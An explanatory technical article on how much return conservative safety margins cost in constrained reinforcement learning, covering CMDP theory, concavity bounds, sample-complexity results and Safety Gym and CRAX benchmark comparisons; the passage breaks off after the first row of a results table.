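# The performance price of conservative safety margins

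## What a safety margin is and how its price is measured

A safety margin is the distance between a limit that a system must not exceed and a stricter limit that its designers make it keep to. Bridges have margins because nobody knows their future loads exactly. Learning agents and automatic controllers likewise have them because they act on estimates of danger that may be wrong. A margin reduces violations and usually reduces performance too. The loss varies a great deal with the task and with how designers build in the margin.

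*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, OpenAI, 2019) introduced a task in which a simulated robot turns and drives across a flat floor. The robot earns reward for approaching a marked goal and for reaching it, after which a new goal appears somewhere else. Circles on the floor mark hazard zones, and a separate counter goes up by one for every time step the robot spends inside one. When the direct path to a goal crosses a circle, the robot faces a basic trade-off between getting the reward sooner and keeping the counter low.

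### The constrained problem

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries out actions and gradually learns a policy, a rule that picks an action in each situation. Its return is the total reward it collects in one run of the task, called an episode. The counter supplies a second signal, the cost, which measures danger or rule-breaking. This cost is different from lost performance and from harm. The hazard circles have no physical effect on the robot, so a cost of 1 records that the robot broke a rule but doesn't measure the damage a real hazard would have done.

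A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) puts the two signals together. Writing J(π) for the expected return of a policy π and C(π) for its expected total cost per episode, the problem is:

maximise J(π) = E[Σ rₜ] subject to C(π) = E[Σ cₜ] ≤ d

Here rₜ and cₜ are the reward and the cost at step t, and d is the cost limit, which a human chooses. A problem is feasible if at least one policy satisfies all its constraints.

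A designer could instead subtract a fixed penalty for each unit of cost from the reward. Ray and colleagues object that nobody can work out in advance which penalty corresponds to the level of safety wanted. Too small a penalty produces unsafe behaviour, and the agent may learn nothing if the penalty is too large. The Lagrangian method adjusts the penalty during training. The agent maximises J(π) − λ(C(π) − d), where λ is the Lagrange multiplier. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, λ grows while the agent's cost exceeds the limit d, which increases the penalty for unsafe actions. At the optimum, λ is the return gained per unit of extra cost allowed. If λ is 0.4, raising the limit from 25 to 26 increases the return by about 0.4.

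### Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium

The robot task belongs to Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments that Ray and colleagues published for research on constrained agents. Its three robots are Point (the one described above), a wheeled Car and a four-legged Doggo. Each can do one of three tasks: moving to goals (Goal), pressing the correct button (Button) or pushing a box to a goal (Push). Level 0 has no dangers, level 1 has some and level 2 has many, so "PointGoal1" means the Point robot on the Goal task at level 1. The dangers include hazard zones, fragile vases, fixed pillars and moving objects called gremlins. The layout changes at random with every episode, so an agent cannot memorise a safe route.

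By default, an unsafe step incurs a cost of 1, whatever happened in it. An episode lasts 1,000 steps and the customary limit is 25, which allows unsafe contact in 2.5 per cent of steps on average. The software lets the user set the limit. The figure of 25 comes from the original experiments, not from any analysis of acceptable risk, which matters when a later experiment treats 20 as cautious or 40 as lax.

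In *Safety-Gymnasium*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the suite and added two robots, tasks with speed limits, camera input, settings with several agents and a library of 16 algorithms. They kept the cost limit of 25 for their comparisons. On PointGoal1, an agent trained with PPO, a standard algorithm that ignores cost, incurred a cost of about 48 per episode, or 1.93 times the limit. Lim and Yoo (2026), in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism*, still use 25 for their versions of the Goal task.

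### Five ways to build in a margin

An agent trained to maximise return tends to use its whole cost allowance, because leaving some unused usually means a lower return. It therefore ends up close to the limit, where any underestimate of cost leads to a violation.

The simplest remedy is to lower the cost limit. The real limit is 25, but the designers enter 20 into the training algorithm, so the margin δ is 5.

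Control engineers more often face a limit on a physical quantity that must hold at every moment, such as the temperature in a reactor. They call the margin a back-off. If the process state x must satisfy g(x) ≤ 0, a controller with back-off b must satisfy g(x) + b ≤ 0. With a ceiling of 400 kelvin and a back-off of 5, the controller plans for a maximum of 395. Unlike a single limit on an episode's total, the back-off can change from one moment to the next. *Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization* (2020) recommends the smallest b that still guarantees the constraint is met, because a large one makes the policy too cautious and reduces performance.

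Designers can also keep the limit and deliberately overestimate the cost. Lim and Yoo add two allowances to the estimate, one for the randomness of a finite sample and one for the fact that some samples start from situations that earlier policies produced. They prove that if the enlarged estimate is within the limit, the true expected cost is too, with a stated probability, provided the second allowance is large enough. Adding 5 to an estimate gives the same inequality as subtracting 5 from the limit, so a uniform allowance is equivalent to a lower limit.

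The equivalence no longer holds when the addition varies from place to place. Gao, Ding and colleagues found in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2025) that learned cost estimates are consistently too low during training. When an agent over its limit looks for the action with the lowest estimated cost, it tends to pick one whose cost is underestimated, and the error then spreads to the estimates for earlier steps. Their method adds an extra cost in situations that resemble ones recorded as unsafe. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) similarly uses high estimates of the probability of failure, but its experiments still produced some failures with the permitted threshold set to zero, mainly because of errors early in training.

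Designers can also create a margin by setting a stricter risk level. A chance constraint caps the probability of a violation, and designers can lower that cap, for example from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. They can also limit conditional value at risk, which is the average cost over a chosen worst fraction of episodes. If the worst tenth of episodes must average no more than 25, the overall mean falls below 25 whenever episode costs vary, which creates a margin without an explicit δ. In process control, the risk level often determines the back-off. *Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization* (2020), for example, looks for the smallest back-off that meets the required probability.

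The calculation itself can add some caution. *Safe Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control* (2021) splits a joint requirement on several constraints into a separate requirement for each. For instance, dividing a 5 per cent allowed risk of violating any constraint equally among ten constraints leaves each with 0.5 per cent. If the same disturbances tend to cause several violations at once, the true risk of violating any constraint is well under 5 per cent.

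Finally, a cautious safety filter can stand between the agent and the machine. It passes a proposed action if that action is safe and otherwise replaces it with a nearby one that is. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, describe the main designs:

- Reachability analysis computes the largest set of states from which the system can stay within its constraints, but the work grows exponentially with the number of state variables.
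- A control barrier function scores how far inside a safe set the system is, and lets that score fall by only part of its value at each step, so the system has to slow its approach to the edge.
- A predictive filter checks that a backup plan exists which would bring the system to a small region already known to be safe.

Barrier functions generally cover only part of the true safe set. The agent is not allowed to enter the rest, which acts as a margin. This margin results from the limits of what the engineers could compute, and planning for worst-case disturbances widens it further.

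### The price, and the losses that resemble it

Let J*(d) be the best return that any policy can attain while keeping its expected cost within d. The price of a margin δ is then:

J*(d) − J*(d−δ)

The price can be expressed in units of return or as a share of J*(d). It is never negative, because every policy that satisfies the stricter limit also satisfies the looser one. For a narrow margin it is roughly λδ, and how it grows for wider margins depends on the shape of J*. If the margin is so wide that no policy meets the stricter limit, the problem is infeasible and J*(d−δ) does not exist. The price of other kinds of margin is also measured by comparing the best performance with and without the added caution.

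Researchers seldom observe J*. They observe trained agents, which lose return for two further reasons. The training algorithm may fail to find the best policy for the cost the agent incurs, and the agent may incur less cost than even the stricter limit allows. Suppose the real limit is 25 and the margin is 5, and the trained agent ends with a cost of 12 and a return of 11. With invented values for J*, the loss divides as follows.

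| Source of lost return | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the margin | J*(25) − J*(20) | 20 − 18 = 2 |
| Unused budget | J*(20) − J*(12) | 18 − 15 = 3 |
| Training failure | J*(12) − the agent's return | 15 − 11 = 4 |

The agent's return is 9 below the best permissible return, and the margin accounts for 2 of that. Attributing the whole shortfall to the margin would overstate its effect on return by a factor of 4.5.

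Benchmark results contain losses of this kind even without a margin. Ji and colleagues express returns as a share of unconstrained PPO's. On PointGoal1, they report a return of 0.53 for RCPO, with a cost at 99 per cent of the limit, and 0.71 for PCPO, with a cost at 82 per cent. RCPO had a lower return despite its higher cost, so its shortfall against PCPO is a failure of training. On DoggoGoal1, the Lagrangian version of PPO had a cost of 0.00 and a return of 0.05, while CPO reached 0.30 with a cost at half the limit. The Lagrangian policy seems to have kept its cost low by largely failing to do the task.

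However, low cost alone does not establish the diagnosis. On DoggoPush1, both algorithms had a cost of 0.00, but their returns were 0.09 and 0.46. Neither agent used any of its cost budget, so extra budget cannot explain the gap. Ray and colleagues had already found that constrained algorithms struggled to learn to walk safely with the Doggo robot, even though unconstrained ones walked well.

Comparing a constrained agent with an unconstrained one is also misleading. Across the 18 constrained Safety Gym environments, the Lagrangian versions of PPO and of a related algorithm, TRPO, earned 24 and 33 per cent of unconstrained PPO's return. Most of unconstrained PPO's return was never available within the rules, so the gap includes the return lost by having any limit at all. A margin's price should be measured from the best policy that keeps to the limit.

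Lim and Yoo measure the price more directly, because they trained the same algorithm with and without a margin. With 8,000 simulated robots in parallel on the Point version of the Goal task, the margin lowered average cost from 27.02 to 21.19 and average return from 21.23 to 18.83, an 11 per cent loss of return. With 2,000 robots, the smaller samples gave less accurate estimates, so the margin had to be wider. Cost fell from 27.08 to 13.88 and return from 14.57 to 7.56, a loss of 48 per cent. Neither percentage is quite the price as defined above, because the agents without a margin exceeded the cost limit of 25 and gained some of their return by doing so.

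### Measuring violations

The benefit of a margin depends on how one counts violations, and the word has two senses. It can mean a single unsafe step, of which a limit of 25 tolerates many, or an average total above the limit. Mean cost per episode is the usual measure, and it is indifferent to how the unsafe steps fall. Consider two stretches of twelve steps:

A: 0 1 0 0 1 0 0 1 0 0 1 0

B: 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 0

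A and B each have a total cost of 4. In A, the robot enters the edges of hazards and leaves immediately, while in B it stays inside one hazard for four consecutive steps. If the hazard were a hot surface, the robot would only get warm in A but could be ruined in B.

Duration, the length of the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps, separates the two. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) built a measure on it in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*. They divide the longest run in each episode by the episode's length, take the highest value in each batch of episodes and average these values over a stretch of training. In their illustration, two paths have similar total cost, but their longest runs are 8 steps and 3 steps. They argue that long violations do more harm than a few occasional ones, which is plausible for heat or radiation but much less so for collisions, because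 a collision can happen in a single step.

Depth is how far the system goes past a limit, for example the number of degrees above a maximum temperature. Most Safety Gym results don't measure depth because they use a signal that is 1 for any unsafe step and 0 otherwise.

Averages across episodes also hide differences. Ten episodes with a cost of 20 each have a mean of 20, and so do nine episodes with no cost and one with 200. The share of episodes with any unsafe step is 100 per cent in the first set and 10 per cent in the second, but the share with a cost above 25 is zero in the first and 10 per cent in the second, so the two measures rank the sets in opposite orders. Ray and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in the cost rate, the measure they recommend for training, which is total cost divided by the total number of steps, because a run that swings between very safe and very unsafe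 behaviour can score the same as a steady one. Scores that combine return and violation in one number have these problems too, and they also require a choice of how much return offsets a given amount of violation. Adding a margin by lowering the limit on the mean from 25 to 20 would not solve the problem, since the set with the 200 would still meet the limit.

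## What the mathematics predicts as a margin widens

The return lost to a safety margin depends on how J*, the best attainable return, changes with the cost limit. If the limit applies to expected cost and policies may randomise, J* is concave in the limit, so each further unit of margin lowers J* by at least as much as the last. The loss can be small for the first few units and very large for later ones.

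### An example with three routes

A delivery robot makes one trip per episode and has three routes to choose from. The fast route has a return of 10 and a cost of 40, the medium route 8 and 15, and the slow route 0 and 5. The limit on expected cost is 25.

The fast route exceeds the limit, and the medium route is 10 units below it. The best policy takes the fast route in 40 per cent of episodes and the medium route in 60 per cent, for an average cost of exactly 25 and an average return of 8.8. Adding a margin changes how often the policy takes each route.

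| Margin | Stricter limit | Best policy | Return | Price | Share of 8.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 40% fast, 60% medium | 8.8 | 0 | 0% |
| 5 | 20 | 20% fast, 80% medium | 8.4 | 0.4 | 5% |
| 10 | 15 | always medium | 8.0 | 0.8 | 9% |
| 15 | 10 | 50% medium, 50% slow | 4.0 | 4.8 | 55% |
| 20 | 5 | always slow | 0 | 8.8 | 100% |
| over 20 | under 5 | none (infeasible) | – | – | – |

Up to a margin of 10, the robot swaps the fast route for the medium one, and each unit of margin lowers performance by 0.08. Beyond 10, it has to swap the medium route for the slow one, and each unit lowers performance by 0.8. Someone who had tested only margins of 5 and 10 and extrapolated in a straight line would expect a margin of 15 to lower performance by 1.2, a quarter of the true loss.

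At a margin of 20, the robot always takes the route that earns nothing. Better training wouldn't increase its earnings, because no other policy meets the stricter limit.

### Why the curve is concave

The proof needs only a coin. Take two limits, d₁ and d₂, and a best policy for each. Before every episode, toss a coin that comes up heads with probability μ, and run the first policy on heads and the second on tails. The expected cost of this mixture is at most μd₁ + (1−μ)d₂, and its expected return is μJ*(d₁) + (1−μ)J*(d₂). The best policy for the intermediate limit must do at least as well, so:

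J*(μd₁ + (1−μ)d₂) ≥ μJ*(d₁) + (1−μ)J*(d₂)

This inequality is the definition of a concave function.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the agent does not need a coin flip to mix two policies, because a single policy that randomises its actions at each step can match the mixture exactly. The proof describes a policy by its occupation measure, which records how often the agent is in each situation and takes each action. Return and cost are both weighted sums over this measure, and the average of two occupation measures is always the occupation measure of some third policy.

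They multiply a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where γ is just below 1, which makes the effective length of the task 1/(1−γ). They also show that the result nearly holds for neural networks that can approximate any policy closely, although small errors in the policy can grow by a factor of 1/(1−γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99. Their concavity result applies to the best possible policies. Training may find worse ones, so the curves in benchmark experiments that vary the cost limit need not be concave.

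With finitely many states and actions, finding the best occupation measure is a linear programme, a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. MOSEK's *Sensitivity Analysis*, a software manual, explains that the optimal value of a linear programme forms straight segments when plotted against one of its bounds. The three-route curve has this form, with a kink at a limit of 15, where the robot has no fast trips left to give up. Such kinks are normal in finite problems, and the performance lost per unit of margin can jump at each one.

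### A lower and an upper bound on the price

Designers rarely know the whole curve, but two pieces of information are enough to bound the price.

One is λ, the Lagrange multiplier at the original limit. Paternain and colleagues prove that the constrained problem has no duality gap, provided that some policy satisfies every constraint with room to spare (Slater's condition). In other words, with the right λ, the best attainable value of the penalised objective equals J*(d). For every policy π, therefore:

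J(π) − λ(C(π) − d) ≤ J*(d)

Let π be the best policy for the stricter limit. Its cost is at most d − δ, so the penalty term adds at least λδ to its return. Therefore J*(d−δ) + λδ ≤ J*(d), which means the stricter limit lowers the best achievable return by at least λδ.

The other piece of information is a known safe policy, with a cost d₀ below the limit and a return J₀. Run this policy in a share δ/(d−d₀) of episodes and the best policy for the original limit in the rest. The average cost falls by exactly δ. The return falls by the same share of the difference between J*(d) and J₀. The best policy for the stricter limit does at least as well as this mixture, so for any margin up to d − d₀:

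λδ ≤ price ≤ δ/(d−d₀) × (J*(d) − J₀)

The gap between the limit and the safe policy's cost is d − d₀. By the upper bound, a margin that takes up a quarter of this gap loses at most a quarter of the return that the best policy earns beyond the safe policy's.

In the three-route example, λ is 0.08 at the limit of 25. With the slow route as the safe policy, the price of a margin of 15 is bounded between 1.2 and 6.6, and the true price is 4.8. A better safe policy narrows the range. With the medium route as the safe policy, the upper and lower bounds are both 0.08δ for margins up to 10, so the price is exactly 0.08δ.

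The multiplier is a less helpful guide at a kink. If the original limit were exactly 15, every value of λ from 0.08 to 0.8 would satisfy the definition, but each unit of margin would lower performance by 0.8. A multiplier of zero means that more budget would not improve the best policy's performance. With a limit of 60, the robot would always take the fast route, which uses 40 units of the budget, so the first 20 units of margin would not lower performance.

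### Where the price comes in steps

Some systems cannot randomise. Suppose the delivery company must use one fixed route. Under the limit of 25, it chooses the medium route, for a return of 8. A margin of up to 10 leaves the return unchanged, because the medium route still qualifies. Any wider margin forces the company onto the slow route and reduces the return to zero. Neither bound is reliable here. The multiplier is zero at the original limit, so it does not predict the drop, and the upper bound would put the loss from a margin of 11 at no more than 4.4, when the actual loss is 8.

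The company may have good reason to insist, because the randomised policy meets the limit only on average, and its cost is 40 on four trips in ten.

Constraints that must hold at every moment can produce the same steps. A robot 0.6 metres wide has 0.2 metres of clearance on each side in the centre of a doorway 1.0 metre wide. Any margin up to 0.2 metres a side leaves the route open and causes no loss of performance, if the robot can follow its path accurately. A margin of 0.21 metres closes the route. If the only other route takes a minute longer, the loss jumps from zero to a minute, and if there is no other route, the task becomes infeasible. Randomising doesn't help, because every passage has to respect the margin. Tests at 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15 metres would show no loss, and their results could not be used to predict the loss at 0.25.

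Hard constraints don't always behave like this. If the system's dynamics are linear, its objective is concave and the permitted region is convex, the average of two permitted trajectories is also permitted, so the averaging argument works without a coin flip. The argument fails at the doorway because a path through the door and a path around the wall can average to a path through the wall.

With a chance constraint, tightening the permitted probability and tightening the cost threshold can both look like modest extra caution but reduce the return by very different amounts. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (Lu and Yi, 2026) points out that the policies satisfying such a constraint generally form a nonconvex set. Suppose that the delivery robot's cost may exceed 25 in at most 5 per cent of episodes. The best policy takes the fast route in 5 per cent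 of episodes and the medium route in the rest, for a return of 8.1. Cutting the permitted probability to 1 per cent reduces the return only to 8.02. Keeping it at 5 per cent but cutting the threshold from 25 to 14 makes every medium trip a violation, and the best return falls to 0.5.

### How errors combine

The bounds take the width of the margin as given, but in practice the width usually follows from an assumption about how many things will go wrong at once.

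*The Price of Robustness* (Bertsimas and Sim, 2004) studies how widening a margin affects performance in optimisation problems whose constraints contain uncertain numbers. An older approach protected the solution against all of these numbers taking their worst values at once. The paper's method lets the designer choose how many to protect against. In one example, a planner selects from 200 items to maximise total value, and the total weight must not exceed 4,000. Each item has a nominal weight between 20 and 29, and its true weight can differ by up to 10 per cent.

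Without any protection, the best selection was worth 5,592. Protecting against all the worst cases at once reduced this to 5,283, a loss of 5.5 per cent. Protecting against about 37 worst cases guaranteed that the probability of overloading was at most 0.57 per cent and reduced the original value by only 1.54 per cent.

Partial protection loses less than full protection mostly because its margin is narrower. Under full protection, the nominal weight plus 10 per cent must fit within 4,000, so the nominal weight can be at most 3,636, which leaves a margin of 364. Partial protection allows for 37 worst cases, and no item can exceed its nominal weight by more than 2.9, so its margin is at most about 107. The loss per unit of margin is therefore at least 0.80 for partial protection and 0.85 for full protection. With 200 items of varied value and weight, the planner can always give up an item only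 slightly better than the last one removed, so the loss shows no sharp kink like the one between the medium and slow routes.

The 0.57 per cent depends on the errors being independent and equally likely to go either way, so that heavy items tend to offset light ones. If all the weights came from a single scale that read 10 per cent low, the selection would be overloaded by nearly 300 units. Gao and colleagues found similarly consistent underestimates in learned costs, and the narrow margin would offer much less protection against them.

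Risks also add up over time. In *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019) wanted an agent to stay safe throughout an episode with a stated probability, such as 95 per cent. They replaced this requirement with a limit on the average probability of being unsafe at each step, which standard algorithms handle more easily. A limit of 5 per cent would be far too lax, because it allows an average of 50 unsafe steps in a 1,000-step episode, and every episode could contain some. Dividing the 5 per cent by the number of steps lowers the limit on the expected number of unsafe steps from 50 to 0.05. They prove that this is sufficient, because the probability of at least one unsafe step is never greater than the expected number of them.

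Their theorem assumes that a policy this safe exists, but they acknowledge that there may be none. The limit is also stricter than necessary when unsafe steps come in runs. If each lapse lasts 20 steps, an expected total of 0.05 unsafe steps per episode allows a lapse in only 0.25 per cent of episodes, one twentieth of the 5 per cent that the designers were willing to accept.

### How much data an exact guarantee needs

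More data reduces the errors that a margin has to cover, and learning theory describes this tradeoff. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári, 2022) compares two goals for an agent learning how its environment responds. Under relaxed feasibility, the agent's return must be within ε of the best possible, and it may exceed the cost limit by up to ε. Under strict feasibility, the same return requirement applies, but the agent may not exceed the limit at all. Both guarantees hold with high probability.

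They assume that the numbers of states S and actions A are finite, that the rewards and costs are already known, and that a simulator can supply a sample of what happens next for any state and action. The answer depends on the room ζ, the distance between the limit and the lowest expected cost that any policy can attain. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) reaches matching conclusions for an agent without a simulator, which learns from whole episodes of H steps. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the data requirements are:

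| Setting | Violations up to ε | No violations |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted, with a simulator (Vaswani and colleagues) | SA / ((1−γ)³ε²) | SA / ((1−γ)⁵ε²ζ²) |
| Episodes of H steps, without a simulator (*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*) | SAH³ / ε² | SAH⁵ / (ε²ζ²) |

Relaxed feasibility requires the same amount of data as a problem with no constraint. Strict feasibility multiplies that amount by 1/((1−γ)ζ)² in the discounted case and by (H/ζ)² in the episodic case. Both factors equal 1/z², where z is the room ζ as a share of the largest possible total cost. If the room is a tenth of that total, the agent needs about 100 times as much data. In an episode of 1,000 steps with a limit of 25, z is at most 0.025, so the factor is at least 1,600. Safety Gym uses these settings, but the theorems don't cover its continuous states, so the figure only gives a sense of scale.

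The extra factor arises because the margin reduces the return. The algorithm estimates the environment from samples, then solves the estimated problem with a limit stricter by Δ, which must be at least as large as the error in its cost estimates. The stricter limit reduces the return by up to 2Δλ, with the 2 included because the policy that is best in the true environment may look up to Δ more dangerous than it is. As in the upper bound above, λ can be as large as the greatest possible return divided by the room, or roughly 1/((1−γ)ζ). Keeping the loss below ε therefore requires a Δ of around ε(1−γ)ζ. The number of samples needed to estimate cost that accurately grows as 1/Δ², which produces the extra factor.

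Vaswani and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case. They construct a family of problems that differ in a single transition probability. In these problems, a tiny error in the estimated cost makes the best policy look infeasible, and the remaining policies are much worse. On easier tasks, where J* is nearly flat around the limit, λ is small and a rough estimate with a generous margin loses very little performance.

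Two later papers extend the approach. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) finds the same 1/ζ² when performance is a long-run average per step, and tightens the limit by εζ/32. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) tightens several limits at once. This requires knowing how much room a single policy can leave under all of them, because limits that can each be met alone may be impossible to meet together.

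If the necessary margin shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, four times the data should halve it. Lim and Yoo's results, described in the previous section, roughly fit this prediction. With 8,000 robots instead of 2,000, their margin reduced cost by 5.8 instead of 13.2, a difference of a factor of 2.3. However, the two sets of agents also differed in how well they had learned the task.

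For chance constraints, Lu and Yi find a different relationship. They compare their agent with the best policy whose probability of violation is at least ρ below the permitted one. The data requirement is a sum of two terms:

SA × [1/((1−γ)³ε²) + 1/((1−γ)ρ²)]

The first term is the data needed for accuracy in the return, and the second is the data needed for certainty about safety. They prove that both are unavoidable, again apart from logarithmic factors. Halving ρ quadruples the second term. A larger ρ reduces the data needed but weakens the guarantee, which doesn't count the return that the best policy loses by staying ρ away from the limit. If no policy passes the tightened test, their algorithm reports the problem as unresolved. The result assumes that each action can lead to only a bounded number of next states, and that the designers have a planner that can solve the constrained problem,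 which may be computationally very hard.

### Margins that shrink during operation

An agent that learns while it operates can start with a wide margin and narrow it as its estimates improve. Theorists judge such schemes by regret, the total return lost over T episodes compared with always using the best permissible policy. A fixed margin that lowers return by 0.4 per episode adds 0.4T to the regret. The average loss per episode can approach zero only if the loss caused by the margin does too.

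In *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, Zuo, Wang and He (2026) propose FlexDOME, an algorithm whose margin in episode t is proportional to t^(−1/6), apart from a logarithmic factor. They add up violations without letting a safe episode offset an unsafe one, and they add up shortfalls in return, called regret, the same way. With high probability, the total violation stays nearly constant as the number of episodes T increases, while the regret grows no faster than T^(5/6), apart from logarithmic factors.

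In the proof, the agent's errors shrink at least as fast as t^(−1/6) and the margin shrinks no faster than that, so after an initial period the margin covers the error in every episode and violations stop accumulating. The margin reduces return by at most its width times H/Ξ, where H is the number of steps in an episode and Ξ is how far some safe policy stays within the constraint. Zuo and colleagues derive this by mixing the best policy with the safe one, as in the upper bound above. The sum of t^(−1/6) over T episodes grows as T^(5/6).

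This margin shrinks so slowly that halving it takes 64 times as many episodes. After a million episodes, a regret of T^(5/6) means an average loss of 0.1 per episode, ignoring constants, compared with 0.001 for the √T that other methods achieve. Total violations under those methods also grow as √T, and their guarantees apply to an average over all the policies tried, whereas FlexDOME's extend to the policy the agent ends up with. The best earlier algorithm with that property had regret and violations that both grew as T^(6/7).

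FlexDOME requires finite numbers of states and actions, an environment that doesn't change, and at least one policy that satisfies the constraints with some slack. The agent need not know this policy, but the algorithm takes the amount of slack as an input. Calling the violation "nearly constant" also obscures a long initial period when the margin may exceed the available slack. The proof assumes the greatest possible loss in each episode of this period, and the bound on the period's length grows with at least the ninth power of H.

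Zuo and colleagues tested the algorithm on random problems with 20 states, 5 actions and 5 steps per episode. They divided the theoretical margin by 100,000 because it was too conservative, and violations still stayed close to zero. The exponent in the formula describes how the margin should shrink over time, but on these small problems the formula did not predict how wide the margin needed to be or how much performance would be lost.

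Results for control with continuous states assume more structure. Hutchinson, Jiang and Alizadeh (2026), in *Rate-Optimal Regret for the Safe Learning-based Control of the Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulator*, consider a system whose next state is a linear function of the current state and the control input, plus Gaussian noise. The controller has to keep a quadratic penalty on states and inputs low without knowing the system's coefficients. It must also satisfy linear constraints at every time step with a stated probability. They prove a regret of order √T over T time steps, apart from logarithmic factors. This is also the best possible rate without constraints. Earlier work on systems with several dimensions had reached T^(2/3).

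The algorithm first picks the controller that would be best if the uncertain coefficients were as favourable as the data allows. It then blends the statistical spread of states and inputs under this controller with the spread under a controller known to be safe, giving the safe one as little weight as it can while still verifying the constraints. That weight shrinks as the estimates improve. The method needs a safe controller from the start. Either applying no input must keep the system stable and satisfy the constraints with room to spare, or the designers must already have a linear controller that does. The noise must also affect every part of the state, and the designers must know an upper bound on the size of the coefficients.

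The T^(2/3) and √T results concern different problems, so the improvement from one to the other does not measure the advantage of chance constraints over stricter ones. The earlier work required constraints to hold for every possible disturbance within a bounded range, whereas Gaussian noise has no bound. Hutchinson and colleagues compare their controller with the best linear one that satisfies the same chance constraints. Their regret therefore includes the loss due to caution while learning, but not the loss from choosing a 1 per cent risk over a 5 per cent one.

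A better rate also doesn't guarantee a smaller loss on a particular task. For example, with invented constants, a regret of 1,000√T is larger than one of 2T^(2/3) until T passes 15 million billion steps. The loss on a given task depends on the constants and on the shape of J* near the limit, and the rates include neither.

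## Benchmark experiments that vary the cost limit

Researchers can estimate how much a safety margin reduces performance by training one algorithm several times on the same task, changing only the cost limit, and comparing the returns. Benchmark studies usually use a single limit, so the evidence consists of a few such comparisons, some from experiments with another purpose. The estimated loss ranges from almost nothing to more than two thirds of the return, partly because some agents trained badly.

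### Three limits in CRAX

In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained PPO-Lagrangian with cost limits of 15, 25 (the default) and 35. CRAX is a suite of eight simulated tasks, each with three levels of difficulty. It runs on graphics processors, which makes repeated training practical. The tasks include harder versions of Safety-Gymnasium's Goal and Push, and new ones such as crouching under a low ceiling (Height) and stepping between hazard zones (Pathway).

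The agents adapted their cost to each limit. Return fell by much more when the limit dropped from 25 to 15 than it rose when the limit increased from 25 to 35. A concave curve would show this pattern, but three limits give only two differences to compare. A tight limit can also make a task harder to learn, because the agent exceeds the limit in most of what it tries and makes little progress, and this would bend the curve in the same direction. The experiment therefore supports the general warning that the next 10 units of margin may lower return by more than the last 10 did, but it does not separate the two causes.

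### Limits that make no difference

A cost limit does not reduce performance if the best policy would stay within it anyway. On the easiest versions of Height and Pathway, PPO trained without any constraint ended with costs of 20.2 and 15.0, both below the limit of 25. Raising the limit to 35 would not have helped these agents, and on Pathway a safety margin of almost 10 would not have affected PPO.

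The constrained agents nevertheless differed widely on these tasks. On Pathway, their returns ranged from 877 to 9,137. On Height, unconstrained PPO earned 5,230 and PPO-Lagrangian earned 2,793, or 47 per cent less, although PPO-Lagrangian's cost averaged 6.4 and never exceeded the limit during training. The multiplier starts at zero and should grow only when the cost exceeds the limit, so in principle the two agents should have learned the same behaviour. One possible explanation is that the software compares the cost per step with the limit divided by the full length of an episode. If the robot falls and the episode ends early, the cost per step can exceed that threshold even though the total cost is below 25, and the penalty then grows.

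Whether a limit seems to matter also depends on the algorithm. Tomilin and colleagues ran a smaller comparison with SAC, a standard algorithm that learns from stored experience. Without a constraint, SAC exceeded a cost of 25 on Height, where PPO had stayed below it. The Lagrangian version of SAC kept to the limit and earned 4,988, while PPO-Lagrangian earned 2,719 in the same comparison. PPO's low cost on Height therefore reflects the particular policies it found, and better policies may well need more of the budget.

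SAC-Lagrangian did the opposite on two other tasks. With a limit of 25, its cost settled at 5.4 on Goal and 0.4 on Velocity, where a four-legged robot must run without exceeding a speed limit. PPO-Lagrangian used most of the allowed cost on both tasks and achieved higher returns. Lowering the limit from 25 to 15 would probably have changed little for SAC-Lagrangian, because its cost was already far below 15. Testing only that algorithm could therefore make a margin of 10 appear to have no effect on return, even though the agent was already losing return by staying 20 to 25 units below the limit.

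On Lift, a six-legged robot must walk while keeping some of its feet off the ground. At the hardest level, with four feet restricted, several constrained algorithms left most of the cost budget unused and had almost no return. PPO-Lagrangian had a return of 0.0 and a cost of 1.4, and four others had returns of 0.1 or less and costs below 2. Unconstrained PPO had a return of 15.6 and a cost of 135.9. Using PPO's policy in 17 per cent of episodes and PPO-Lagrangian's in the rest would give an average return of about 2.7 and an average cost of about 24. This would be a poor way to control a robot, but it would satisfy the limit on expected cost, so the limit did not force a return of zero.

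Whether agents train under the limit from the start can also affect performance. On the hardest level of Pathway, agents that did so were too cautious and left budget unused. Agents that first learned the task without a constraint and then trained under the limit used more of the budget and earned more reward. On Reach, however, where a robotic arm has to touch a target without passing over marked hazards, all but one of the algorithms exceeded the limit after the switch to constrained training.

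### Speed limits and obstacles

The clearest numbers come from *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026). The paper is mainly about learning a constraint from human comparisons, but it also includes PPO-Lagrangian, trained on the true cost, as a reference. The main experiments use higher limits for harder tasks, and a further experiment uses a limit of 20 for every task. Five of the six tasks therefore have results at two limits.

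| Task | Change in limit | Average cost | Return | Loss of return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 20 to 5 | 20.8 to 4.8 | 2,803 to 2,619 | 6.6% |
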